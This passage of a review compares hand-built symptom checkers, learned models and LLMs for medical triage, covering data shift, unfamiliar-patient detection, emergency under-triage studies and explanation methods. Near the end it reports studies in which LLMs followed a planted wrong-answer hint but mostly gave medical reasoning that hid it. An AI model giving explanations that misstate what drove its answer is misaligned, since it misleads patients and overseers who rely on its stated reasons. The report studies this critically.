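| Probabilistic inference | 0.94 | 0.82 |
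| Network trained with laboratory results | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Network trained without them | 0.46 | 0.92 |

The network trained with laboratory results was the best method when those results were available but became the worst when they were missing. It had learned to rely on the most informative inputs, and its training had not prepared it for cases without them. The expert system also lost accuracy without the results, but less than half as much. Retraining solved the problem for cases without laboratory results, but the new network scored only 0.46 when the results were available.

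A chatbot has even less to work with, because its users cannot supply most of what a doctor finds on examination. The researchers took the network trained without laboratory results and removed more of its inputs:

| Information in the test case | Expert system | Probabilistic inference | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms only | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Symptoms and medical history | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
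| Symptoms, history and examination signs | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.92 |

The network did clearly better than probabilistic inference when it had examination signs, but worse when it had only the information a chatbot user could give. Ravuri and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to depend on signs, while probabilistic inference works directly with whatever findings are present. A network trained on symptoms and history alone might have done much better, as the retrained network did without laboratory results, but the paper reports no such test, so the low scores do not show that a network must be poor at diagnosing from symptoms.

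The researchers also tested the methods on imperfect cases, which they made by adding one to five common findings or removing one to five findings at random. These faulty cases made up between 10% and 50% of the test set. The network remained more accurate than the other two methods. Its accuracy improved further when the researchers added two common findings to every training case, which made it less sensitive to irrelevant details. In the hardest setting, accuracy fell only from 92% to about 86%.

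Those tests left out the errors that matter most in triage. Adding "cannot breathe" to a case of sore throat and runny nose could change the correct diagnosis, so for their reported results the researchers added only common findings. When they added findings entirely at random, every method became much less accurate. They could not tell how much of the drop came from poor diagnosis and how much came from cases where the added findings might have changed the correct diagnosis.

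The network also had an advantage in every comparison because its training and test cases came from the same simulator. It could learn the simulator's patterns, including which findings tended to appear together, and these may not match real illness. Plain probabilistic inference did not use such combinations, and the expert system used scores that played no part in generating the cases. The 0.92 therefore partly measures how well the network learned the simulator.

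The network did worse in a small trial with real records. The researchers added intensive-care patients with seven diseases to the training data, and the network ranked the right disease first in 63% of the real test cases. With only two of the diseases, bleeding around the brain and premature birth, it reached 99%. The researchers attributed the lower figure to noisy labels, but these two diseases would also be easy to tell apart, which could explain some of the difference.

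### Evidence from patients' words, hospitals and time

The models that Kannan and colleagues trained on doctors' notes did worse on the 45 audit vignettes than on later notes. A neural network put the right disease in its top three for 82% of the notes but 70% of the vignettes, while a simple linear model fell from 79% to 75%. With so few vignettes, the network's five-point deficit against the linear model amounts to only two or three cases.

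Language models, too, seem to make more errors when cases are worded as patients might put them. Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, used an LLM to retell 1,000 medical exam cases in three voices: a clinician's, one focused on money and work, and one focused on family, tradition and bodily metaphor. The 12 models they tested answered 63.5% of questions correctly in the clinician's voice, but 54.6% and 53.1% in the other two, which is 26% more errors on average.

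In one case, a patient with a form of dementia denied having hallucinations. When the clinical version said "no hallucinations", most models chose the right disease. When another version said the patient denied seeing "phantoms or spirits", most models chose a different dementia that typically causes hallucinations. In triage, the same mistake with a denied red flag would cause over-triage, and missing a metaphor for chest pain would cause under-triage.

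The patient-voice stories were also more than twice as long and usually contained extra details, so wording may not be the only cause, but the gap persisted when the researchers accounted for length and added content. In the 11 models that could rewrite the story as a clinical vignette before answering, doing so cut the gap from 9.8 to 4.7 percentage points, although the rewrites sometimes contained invented details. All 12 models were small by current standards, and the questions were about diagnosis, tests and treatment, not urgency. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) is closer to triage because it includes questions such as whether a patient could manage at home. It found that LLMs changed their advice on such questions more than clinicians did when only the writing style or the patient's gender changed.

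Moving a model between hospitals can also make it less accurate. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied a model that predicted deaths among 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. A model trained at academic hospitals worked at community hospitals, but one trained at community hospitals did worse at academic ones. Accuracy could also fall without a move. When doctors at one hospital changed how often they ordered two blood tests, the model became much worse at ranking the risks of patients with lung disease. An upgrade to a different test, for heart damage, caused no detectable shift, so the size of a change in the hospital's routine was evidently a poor guide to its effect on the model.

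A model's probabilities can become wrong over time even while it still ranks patients well. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, trained a model on emergency visits to an Australian hospital in 2016 and 2017, then ran it on 455,496 visits from the next six years. The model used what the triage nurse had recorded to estimate each patient's chance of needing a hospital bed. They scored its ranking by how often it gave a patient who needed a bed a higher probability than one who didn't. That score was 0.860 in the original data and averaged 0.875 afterwards.

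The average gap between predicted and actual admission rates grew from 1.2 to 4.7 percentage points. The hospital's daily bed forecast, which had been almost exact, was now off by 7.4 beds on average. Retraining the model every three or six months cut that error to between 4.0 and 4.5 beds.

The prior correction multiplies every patient's odds by 11. This changes all the probabilities but leaves the patients in the same order, so a ranking score cannot detect the error in the worked example.

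Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, found the same order of events in four systems already in use at a large healthcare organisation. In the system that warned of ward patients getting worse, the ranking score fell from 0.82 to 0.81 in the first six months and later to 0.78. The calibration slope, which should be 1, fell from 1.01 to 0.88 and then to 0.71. A slope below 1 means that the system generally overestimates high risks and underestimates low ones. Underestimating low risks would lead a triage chatbot to send people home wrongly.

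Some models still perform well years after their training data was collected. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, a Hong Kong model trained on patients from 2008 had a ranking score of 0.85 for patients from 2018, compared with 0.88 for the best training year. But that test measured ranking, which was also the last measure to worsen in Australia.

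None of these hospital systems advises people at home. Many depend on blood tests and vital signs, and the timing and availability of those measurements caused much of the trouble. A chatbot doesn't use them, so it avoids that problem. But its users describe their symptoms in their own way, and its developers usually get much less information about what happened to those users.

### How hand-built and learned systems go out of date

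A hand-built knowledge base can become just as wrong as a learned model. Suppose 40% of people with an early variant of COVID-19 lost their sense of smell, compared with 2% of people without the disease. By Bayes' rule, a normal sense of smell then lowers the odds of COVID-19 by about 39%. If a new variant reduces the odds of losing smell to a quarter of their previous value, only about 14% of people with COVID-19 lose it, and a normal sense of smell should lower the odds of the disease by only 13%. A Bayesian network that still contains the old figure will underestimate the odds of COVID-19 for everyone with a normal sense of smell.

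But a doctor who reads about the new variant can correct that one figure before the clinic has collected any new cases. A neural network has no such figure to edit, so its developers need new cases with reliable labels. If they retrain on all their old data as well, the new cases may be too few to make much difference. Williams and colleagues say this may have been a weakness of their own retraining.

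A Bayesian network also stores disease frequencies separately, as priors, so developers can change them directly. A model that predicts diseases directly from users' answers learns the training frequencies together with everything else, so its developers have to correct its output instead. A red-flag rule doesn't use frequencies, so it gives the same urgent advice in an outbreak as in a quiet month. That protects users from this kind of under-triage, but it also means that the rule cannot adapt.

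One clear advantage of retraining is that it can pick up changes no one has noticed. A knowledge base changes only when someone reads the relevant study and edits the right number. Adding a single disease to a system like Internist-1 took experts weeks, according to an account that Ravuri and colleagues cite.

### Detecting unfamiliar users

A chatbot could avoid some of these errors by recognising users unlike its training patients and passing them to a nurse. This is reasonable because models tend to make more mistakes on patients who differ more from their training data. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) found this pattern at every hospital where it tested a model. A detector can check for low confidence, measure how far a new patient is from the nearest training patients, or learn what ordinary patients look like and flag the rest.

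Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, tested a wide range of methods for estimating a model's uncertainty and found that almost none reliably identified groups of patients unlike those in the training data. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, then tested 24 methods of detecting such patients on two large collections of intensive-care records. They scored each method by how often it rated a random unfamiliar patient as more unusual than a random familiar one, so guessing would score 50%.

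| Familiar patients | Unfamiliar patients | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| One collection of records | The other collection | Best detectors 99% to 100% |
| White patients | Other ethnic groups | Best detector about 61% |
| Over 70 | 70 or younger | About 50% to 57% |

The detectors could identify records from a different source, but performed close to chance when the patients differed only in age. Some neural networks were more confident about patients from that source than about patients like those in the training data, so a detector based on confidence did worse than chance.

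A triage chatbot is likely to encounter cases that are hard to flag. A user who types nonsense is easy to flag, but an older woman whose heart attack causes only tiredness and nausea is harder, because many younger people with a stomach bug give the same answers. Unfamiliar diseases that resemble known ones, like those in *Open Set Medical Diagnosis*, cause the same problem.

Developers can also look for shift in a whole group of users without knowing anyone's diagnosis. Subasri and colleagues compared the model's outputs for recent patients with its outputs for earlier ones. They detected no shift over the whole pandemic period, but when they used a moving 14-day window, they found one in April 2020, during the first wave. This method can warn developers that their users have changed, but it cannot identify which users will get bad advice.

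Simple counts may also help. In Kopanitsa's four systems, failing calibration was more closely linked to missing and delayed inputs than to changes in patients' age or sex, and staff could see these input problems long before they knew patients' outcomes. A chatbot's closest equivalent is the share of questions that users skip or answer with "unclear".

A chatbot can catch some differences without a detector. If it used a model trained without data from anyone over 50, like the one from Kannan and colleagues, it could ask for the user's age and pass older users to a nurse.

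## How language models compare with hand-built symptom checkers

Many people now take their symptoms to a general chatbot instead of a symptom checker. According to OpenAI data from January 2026, reported in Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026), more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health, though many of their questions are unrelated to triage.

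### How an LLM comes to give triage advice

Developers first train an LLM to predict the next word in a very large body of text. A model that can predict how a passage about crushing chest pain continues has learned some medicine, from textbooks and guidelines but also from forums and advertisements. Ordinary people or experts then compare the model's answers, and the developers tune it to produce more of the kind these raters prefer.

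Training an LLM doesn't create a table of diseases or of harms like the one in Babylon's 2018 engine. The model still trades missed emergencies against needless visits, but the balance depends on the training text and the raters' preferences. It will be more reassuring if raters dislike alarming answers and more cautious if they penalize any missed danger. No one has to decide how many needless visits to accept for each additional emergency caught, so researchers can't look the figure up and can only estimate it by testing the model on cases.

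### The ChatGPT Health test

On 7 January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT that users can connect to their medical records. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) began testing it two days later for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Their log lists the underlying model as a small version of GPT-5.

They wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. They entered each version 16 times, varying the patient's race and gender, whether something made it hard to get care, and whether friends or family had made light of the symptoms. This produced 960 prompts. Three doctors had set the reference answers from published guidelines. For half of the cases they accepted only one level of urgency, with these results:

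| Right answer | Scenarios | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 4 | 35.2% | 64.8% | – |
| See a doctor within weeks | 4 | 93.0% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 5 | 76.9% | 21.9% | 1.2% |
| Go to the emergency department | 2 | 48.4% | – | 51.6% |

The chatbot did worst with the least and most urgent cases. Its errors with patients who could have stayed at home were fairly harmless, since it told them to see a doctor but sent none of them to the emergency department, according to Healthcare Brew (2026). Its errors with emergencies were dangerous, since in 33 of 64 answers it told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

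Those 64 answers came from only two scenarios. The chatbot got 5 of 32 answers wrong for a patient with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. It got 28 of 32 wrong for a 36-year-old who had been wheezing for 12 hours and had only partial relief after using a rescue inhaler four times. Its explanations in the second case often mentioned that the patient could still speak in full sentences, but losing that ability is a late sign of a severe attack, so waiting for it may mean getting help too late.

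After a referee questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers added four textbook ones: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and aortic dissection. The chatbot got all 128 answers right. This lowered the share of emergencies it missed from 52% across the original two scenarios to 17% across all six, so the miss rate depended heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose. In the review file for Ramaswamy and colleagues, the same referee pointed out that the 16 variants of each case hardly changed the answers, so the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times". The study does establish that this product, in January 2026, gave unsafe advice about one quite ordinary asthma attack almost every time.

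The chatbot had more trouble with a gradually worsening asthma attack than with an aortic dissection, which is far rarer. This fits poorly with another referee's suggestion that the chatbot did badly on extreme cases because they are rare in its training data. Hospital records contain hardly any dissections, but medical textbooks describe them at length, which probably gives an LLM an advantage over a model trained on records.

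Adding test results sometimes made the chatbot's triage worse. It sent the patient with ketoacidosis to hospital all 16 times when given only symptoms, but failed to do so five times when blood results were added. In some of its explanations, it described the normal potassium level as reassuring.

Other people's reassurance also influenced the chatbot's advice, but less dangerously than some summaries imply. In borderline cases, where the doctors accepted either of two neighbouring levels, the chatbot departed from its usual answer in 13.3% of prompts with the reassurance and 3.3% of those without it. Of these 40 changes, 21 were towards less urgent care, which the study's abstract describes as the majority. Only 3 of the 480 borderline answers fell below the lowest acceptable level, and in the clear urgent cases under-triage was slightly less common with the reassurance than without it.

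### Was the exam format to blame?

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew that "this study design does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, the company argues that ChatGPT Health is meant for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. The researchers' prompts ruled this out by telling the chatbot to use only the information in the message and to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask for more details. Before publication, one referee had asked for open-ended answers. The researchers kept the letters because they make scoring uniform, and argued that real users' messages would probably lead to more errors because they are less complete.

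Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera tested the effect of answer format in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (March 2026). They could not get access to ChatGPT Health, so they used five general models. They gave each model the same asthma case 25 times with lettered answer choices and 25 times asking for a free-text answer. The table shows how often each model recommended emergency care.

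| Model | Choice of letters | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

The letters alone turned safe advice into a failure for three of the models. But when the same researchers ran the original prompts for the two emergencies, letters included, on two models, the ranking reversed. GPT-5.2 was right all 32 times and Claude Opus 4.6 only 16. Removing the exam instructions from those prompts helped some models and harmed others.

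Accuracy rose only modestly over a wider set of cases, the paper's own 17 scenarios, from 63.6% with exam-style prompts to 70.1% with messages written the way a patient might write them. The models still under-triaged the asthma patient in 5 of 25 free-text answers to a message in everyday language. Two of the tested models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, also scored the free-text answers, with no clinician checking them. The paper's title therefore claims too much. The test format can create a failure or hide one, and its effect differs between models, so the 52% is a poor estimate of ordinary users' experience of ChatGPT Health. The true figure could still be high for cases like the asthma attack, because nobody has published a test of the product in free conversation.

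### The same prompts on another product

Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, gave OpenEvidence the same 960 prompts that ChatGPT Health had received. OpenEvidence is an LLM tool for doctors that searches the medical literature before answering. It under-triaged emergencies in 8 of 64 answers (12.5%). ChatGPT Health under-triaged four times as many, and the prompt format alone cannot explain the difference because both tools received the same prompts.

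All eight of OpenEvidence's misses were in the versions without measurements, where it missed a quarter of the emergencies and ChatGPT Health missed nearly half. These figures are more relevant to a triage chatbot because people at home usually have only symptoms to report. Reassurance from friends or family had no measurable effect on OpenEvidence. It over-triaged 68.0% of the patients who could have stayed at home, about the same share as ChatGPT Health. It also declined to choose a triage level in 65 cases, all of them mild and without measurements.

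### Psychiatric emergencies

In March 2026, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues tested 15 LLMs on 112 psychiatric cases, split evenly across four levels of urgency (*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*). The models ranged from the older GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The models under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%, uncertainty range 1.8% to 15.9%). Of their 786 wrong answers, 763 were too urgent, and they chose the right level for only 19.6% of the patients who needed an appointment within a week. They recognised a similar share of emergencies when the researchers left out the four levels and asked for one sentence of advice (96.2%, compared with 94.4% before).

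The models ranked the cases by urgency in much the same order, but their cutoffs between levels differed. Those that missed fewer emergencies also tended to over-triage more of the other patients, like Tool A in the earlier example. Much of the difference between the models was therefore in how cautious their cutoffs were, rather than in medical knowledge.

Developers can't adjust an over-triage penalty in an LLM, as they could in Babylon's engine, but they can reinterpret its output. The researchers worked out a conversion rule for each model. For example, if a model usually overestimates urgency, a rule could change its "within 48 hours" to "within a week". The rules improved accuracy without causing more missed emergencies. But the researchers tested them only on reworded versions of the same cases, so the rules might do worse on new patients.

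In the missed emergencies, the models' explanations often acknowledged that the person was deteriorating badly, then justified waiting because there was no active suicidal intent or violence. The asthma explanations had followed the same pattern, with the absence of the best-known danger sign as a reason to wait. (Whether an LLM's stated reasons are its real ones is a separate problem.)

Real messages would be harder to judge than the ones in this study. An LLM wrote the study's messages, which were typically 564 words long and were supposed to contain every relevant fact. Some of the researchers work for Microsoft, which makes its own health chatbot.

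### What gets lost between the user and the model

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each a detailed description of a patient to play. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from self-care to an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

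When the researchers gave the models the full description directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They chose the right action no more often than the control group did, and they named relevant conditions less often.

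The conversations show where the information disappeared:

| A relevant condition appeared in | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer to the full description | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that the first message left out important details in 16 of them, and that the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. A larger loss of information came after the models replied. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct ones.

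The study did not include a hand-built symptom checker, so it cannot show whether one would have helped more. A checker with fixed questions addresses the first loss because it asks about breathlessness even if the user doesn't think to mention it. It may also reduce the second by ending with a single recommendation.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) show the value of such questions in a study of real back-pain patients, *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage*. In December 2025 they gave two LLMs a brief complaint, then a 33-item questionnaire that included a few examination findings. ChatGPT 5.1 correctly diagnosed 35.0% of the muscle, bone and joint cases from the brief complaint and 87.5% with the questionnaire. But for multiple myeloma, a bone marrow cancer that can first appear as back pain and was the most dangerous disease to overlook, its correct diagnoses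 rose only from 11 of 20 patients to 12.

OpenAI objected that Bean and colleagues had used an older version of ChatGPT and said it has since corrected some of the problems, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). This is fair, since GPT-4o is old and the other two models are no newer. OpenAI also says its GPT-5 models are more likely to ask follow-up questions, according to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026). That could reduce the first loss, but it would not by itself help a user choose between three suggestions.

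### Direct comparisons with hand-built checkers

Very few studies give the same cases to an LLM and to a hand-built checker. Brown (2025) did so in September 2025 for *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, testing GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and NHS 111 online, the rule-based checker that England's health service offers the public. Brown wrote ten cases, five of them emergencies, and ran each one once.

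All three systems got nine cases right. NHS 111 underestimated the urgency of acute glaucoma, offering a call from a nurse to a patient who risked losing their sight and needed to go to hospital at once. Both LLMs overestimated the urgency of a kidney infection, sending the patient to the emergency department although Brown judged that a GP could treat it. Neither mistake is outrageous, since the nurse might have recognised the glaucoma and, as Brown notes, the kidney infection could become dangerous if the GP appointment came late.

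Five emergencies are too few to rank the systems. A tool that misses one emergency in four would still catch all five about a quarter of the time. The scoring also favoured Gemini. For a patient with a suspected ectopic pregnancy, Gemini mentioned less urgent options alongside the emergency department, and Brown counted the most urgent one, though a user might have picked another.

The systems differed most in how they interviewed the patient. NHS 111 recognised three of the emergencies on its opening page and asked between 8 and 22 questions in each of the other seven cases. GPT-5 asked one question across all ten cases, and Gemini asked none. Brown's cases contained the important facts from the start, so the LLMs lost little by asking so few questions. Participants in the Oxford study by Bean and colleagues would have lost more, because their first messages were often incomplete.

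A review of 19 studies offers a broader comparison, though of older systems. Kopka and colleagues found these ranges of triage accuracy in March 2025:

| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom checkers | 11.5% | 90.0% |
| LLMs | 57.8% | 76.0% |
| Lay people | 47.3% | 62.4% |

The best symptom checkers were more accurate than any LLM in the review, and the worst were far less accurate than an average person. Whether an LLM would give more accurate advice therefore depends mainly on which checker it replaces. The figures do not show whether LLMs or symptom checkers missed more emergencies.

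### Six newer models on urological emergencies

Cai, Bi and colleagues report the newest of these tests in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (15 August 2026). They gave 50 cases to Kimi 3.0, DeepSeek V4, Qwen 3.8-MAX, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Ant Afu, a Chinese health assistant. They entered each case three times, in Chinese, as a plain message with no instructions about the form of the answer. Half the cases were emergencies, and some contained misleading cues, such as a patient who played down the symptoms.

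Four of the models recognised every emergency every time. Kimi missed the emergency in one of its 75 answers to emergency cases, and Claude missed it in five. The models rarely sent patients to hospital unnecessarily, but they often confused patients who needed a routine appointment with those who could stay at home.

In one of the cases Claude missed, a 58-year-old man with diabetes had a slight fever, with numbness and swelling between the genitals and the anus. These can be early signs of Fournier gangrene, an infection that destroys tissue and can kill quickly. Claude attributed the numbness partly to diabetes and advised a clinic visit "today or tomorrow", with the emergency department only if his temperature passed 38.5°C, the swelling spread or he developed serious pain. As with the asthma patient, Claude gave too much weight to the signs that were missing.

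The study also found unsafe advice in answers that gave the right urgency level, which a triage score doesn't measure. Kimi and DeepSeek correctly sent a man with a trapped, swollen foreskin to hospital, but added detailed instructions for pushing it back himself, which the two urologists who rated the answers considered unsafe. In all, they judged 28 of the 900 answers dangerous. A doctor can read all of a hand-built checker's advice in advance, because it shows only what people have written for it. An LLM composes new advice for every user, and some of it may be harmful.

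### How often LLMs miss emergencies, and in which direction they err

The table compares the tests. For mild cases, the first four rows count patients who could have stayed at home or waited for routine care, and the last two count any non-emergency that a system sent to hospital.

| Test | System | Different emergencies | Emergency answers not urgent enough | Mild cases rated too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
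| Ramaswamy and colleagues, January 2026 | ChatGPT Health | 6 | 33 of 192 | 65% |
| Jia and colleagues, 2026 | OpenEvidence | 2 | 8 of 64 | 68% |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues, March 2026 | 15 LLMs | 28 | 23 of 415 | 54% |
| Cai and colleagues, August 2026 | Six LLMs | 25 | 6 of 450 | 12% to 49%, depending on the model |
| Brown, September 2025 | GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
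| Brown, September 2025 | NHS 111 online | 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The third column matters more than the fourth, because repeating a case does not add a new emergency. One scenario can dominate the result. Without the asthma patient, ChatGPT Health would have missed 5 of 160 emergencies, or 3%, about the same as the general models. Even 25 emergencies leave much uncertainty, since a model that misses one in ten would catch all 25 about 7% of the time.

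Older hand-built checkers missed many more emergencies. *Benchmarking Triage Capability of Symptom Checkers Against That of Medical Laypersons* reports that 15 checkers recognised 80.6% of emergencies on average, and those Schmieding and colleagues tested in 2020 did worse. Recent LLMs therefore probably catch more clearly described emergencies than a typical free symptom checker of that time, but they may not do better than a well-maintained one. The Swiss checker described earlier put few if any of its 2,543 real patients in danger, and nobody has run a comparable test of a current LLM with real people entering their own symptoms.

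In most of these tests the LLMs erred towards caution, but not all LLMs do. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, ran seven models on the records of 39,375 real emergency patients in Greece. The models' urgency levels agreed only moderately with the doctors' at best, though the doctors' levels also contain errors. When predicting which patients would be admitted to hospital, the models erred in opposite directions. GPT-5 in its fast "Instant" mode identified fewer than a quarter of the patients whom the doctors admitted. Qwen 3 identified about 79% of them, but also predicted admission for more than 40% of those who went home. A developer could therefore turn an over-cautious chatbot into a dangerous one just by replacing its model.

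### Consistency

A rule-based checker can be consistent and still wrong, as with the two Swedish children. An LLM normally chooses its words partly at random, so it can give different advice in response to the same message. Developers can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature.

Harada (2026), in *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, tested GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, on Japanese cases at the usual level of randomness and at a temperature of zero, which makes answers less random. At the usual level, an average of 44% to 46% of the answers to a red-flag case matched the most common answer for that case. At zero, agreement rose to between 91% and 93%, but the advice was no safer. The model under-triaged essentially every red-flag case at both settings, and at zero its usual advice for a sudden, severe headache was self-care.

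The failure rate is limited evidence about ordinary use, because Harada instructed the model to behave like a lay person and avoid medical advice, and many of the answers did include a recommendation that the patient act immediately. The audit still clearly shows why repeatability shouldn't be treated as a sign of safety, since a developer who checked only whether the answers agreed would have preferred the temperature of zero.

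Current models are more consistent at their ordinary settings, but their answers still vary. In the urology test, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same urgency level all three times in 78% of cases, the lowest share of any model, and Ant Afu did so in 96%, the highest. Claude's five missed emergencies came from three cases. It gave nine answers to those cases, five unsafe and four right, so the same patient could have received a right answer or an unsafe one.

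Small differences in wording can also change an LLM's advice. In the study by Bean and colleagues, two participants sent very similar messages describing symptoms of a bleed around the brain. The LLM advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The safeguards around a model can be inconsistent too. ChatGPT Health has a banner that directs users to a suicide crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it with descriptions of seven suicidal patients, each with and without test results. For one patient who had thought about a suicide method, the banner appeared all 16 times when the message left out test results, but never when it included normal laboratory values. The banner never appeared for two other patients who had also thought about a method.

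Users cannot rely on a model's stated confidence to recognise a bad answer. ChatGPT Health's stated confidence averaged 79.3% when it was right and 76.1% when it was wrong, and the gap disappeared once the researchers accounted for case difficulty. In the psychiatric test, the models reported high confidence for all 23 emergencies they missed.

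## What can be explained and repaired

Suppose a 58-year-old woman is having a heart attack. Since this morning she has had an aching jaw, nausea and unusual tiredness, but no chest pain. A triage chatbot advises her to see her GP within a week.

Four people might want to know why the chatbot gave that advice, and the same explanation rarely suits all of them. The woman has to decide, perhaps within minutes, whether to follow the advice, and may have time for only two plain sentences. A nurse who checks the advice needs to see which facts the chatbot used and which it never asked about. If the woman dies, an investigator will have to reconstruct what the version of the program running that day did. An engineer needs the actual cause of the error, however technical, to know what to change so that the next patient like her goes to hospital.

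### One patient, five kinds of explanation

A rule-based checker can list the rules it applied. In this case, the list might show that nausea added "manage at home" and tiredness added "see a GP", with the name of the doctor who approved each rule. Middleton and colleagues required this kind of record for Babylon's 2016 rule graph.

The list shows exactly how the system reached its advice, because the system works by applying those rules. But it includes only the rules that fired, and the woman got the wrong advice because no red-flag rule for jaw pain did. Someone still has to find out whether such a rule existed but also required chest pain, or whether nobody had written one.

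A Bayesian network can show how much each answer contributed. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, the figure by which Bayes' rule multiplies the odds after each answer. With invented numbers:

| Finding | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a heart attack so far |
|---|---|---|
| Before any symptoms | – | 0.3% |
| Aching jaw | 4 | 1.2% |
| Tiredness | 1.5 | 1.8% |
| Nausea | 1.5 | 2.6% |
| No chest pain | 0.3 | 0.8% |

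Under the 1% threshold from the earlier heart attack example, she stays at home because of the ratio in the last row. A cardiologist can dispute that ratio. If it should be 0.45, her risk is 1.2% and she goes to hospital.

This multiplication is exact only if the answers are independent once we know whether she is having a heart attack. In a network with many diseases, a stomach bug could also explain her nausea, so the ratio for nausea would depend on how likely the bug already was. The program can still remove one finding and recalculate, but the separate contributions no longer multiply to the total.

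A linear model such as logistic regression gives a similar table, with weights to add instead of ratios to multiply. The weights accurately show how the model computes its result, but they may be medically wrong, as when the pneumonia data made asthma look protective. A single weight can also mislead when read alone. If nausea and tiredness nearly always occur together in the training data, the model may give most of their joint weight to either one.

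A neural network has no single weight for each answer, so developers estimate each answer's contribution afterwards. One method, LIME, varies the woman's answers many times and fits a simple model to the network's outputs. Another, SHAP, adds her answers in different orders and averages the change each one makes. Suppose the network puts her risk at 1% with neither jaw ache nor nausea, still 1% with either alone, and 9% with both. SHAP credits each symptom with four percentage points. It would give the same credit in a network where each symptom added four points by itself. Only the second network raises the alarm for jaw ache without nausea, so an engineer would want to know which one this was. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* that these methods show which inputs mattered most but not what associations the model has learned.

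An LLM can explain its advice in ordinary language. It might write that nausea and tiredness suggest a virus and that a heart problem is unlikely without chest pain. For the woman, this may be the most useful of the five explanations, since she can read it and object that she has no fever. But the model produces both the advice and the explanation by predicting words, which doesn't guarantee that the stated reasons led to the advice.

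### Whether an LLM's stated reasons are its real ones

An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the answer. Researchers usually test this by changing something and checking whether the answer and the explanation change with it.

Afolabi and colleagues gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 medical exam questions. They asked the models for up to five reasoning steps and the words in the question that each step relied on. They then blanked out the words for one step at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer. This is limited evidence that the models didn't rely on the words they cited, because a question with five clues may have the same answer when any four remain, for a doctor as much as for a model. The researchers treat the 10% as a lower bound.

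Their other result is harder to excuse. They added a line to each question that named a wrong option as the correct answer. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude mentioned the hint in 51% of its explanations, and ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did, so a reader would often have seen a medical argument for an answer that came from the hint. A chatbot user who types "it's probably just a virus" is also giving a hint, though a much weaker one. In the test described earlier, reassurance from friends and family changed some of ChatGPT Health's advice in borderline cases, and a user could not count on the explanation to mention the reassurance.

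The largest of these audits, *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), collected about 364,000 answers from 14 LLMs. The researchers edited medical details in exam questions, for example by changing "acute" to "chronic", negating a finding, or swapping the patient's sex. When they changed a question to ask which drug prevents chronic rather than acute mountain sickness, a small Llama model still reasoned about the acute kind and gave the same answer. Across the 11 models whose reasoning the researchers could read, 72.9% of such edits changed neither the reasoning nor the answer.

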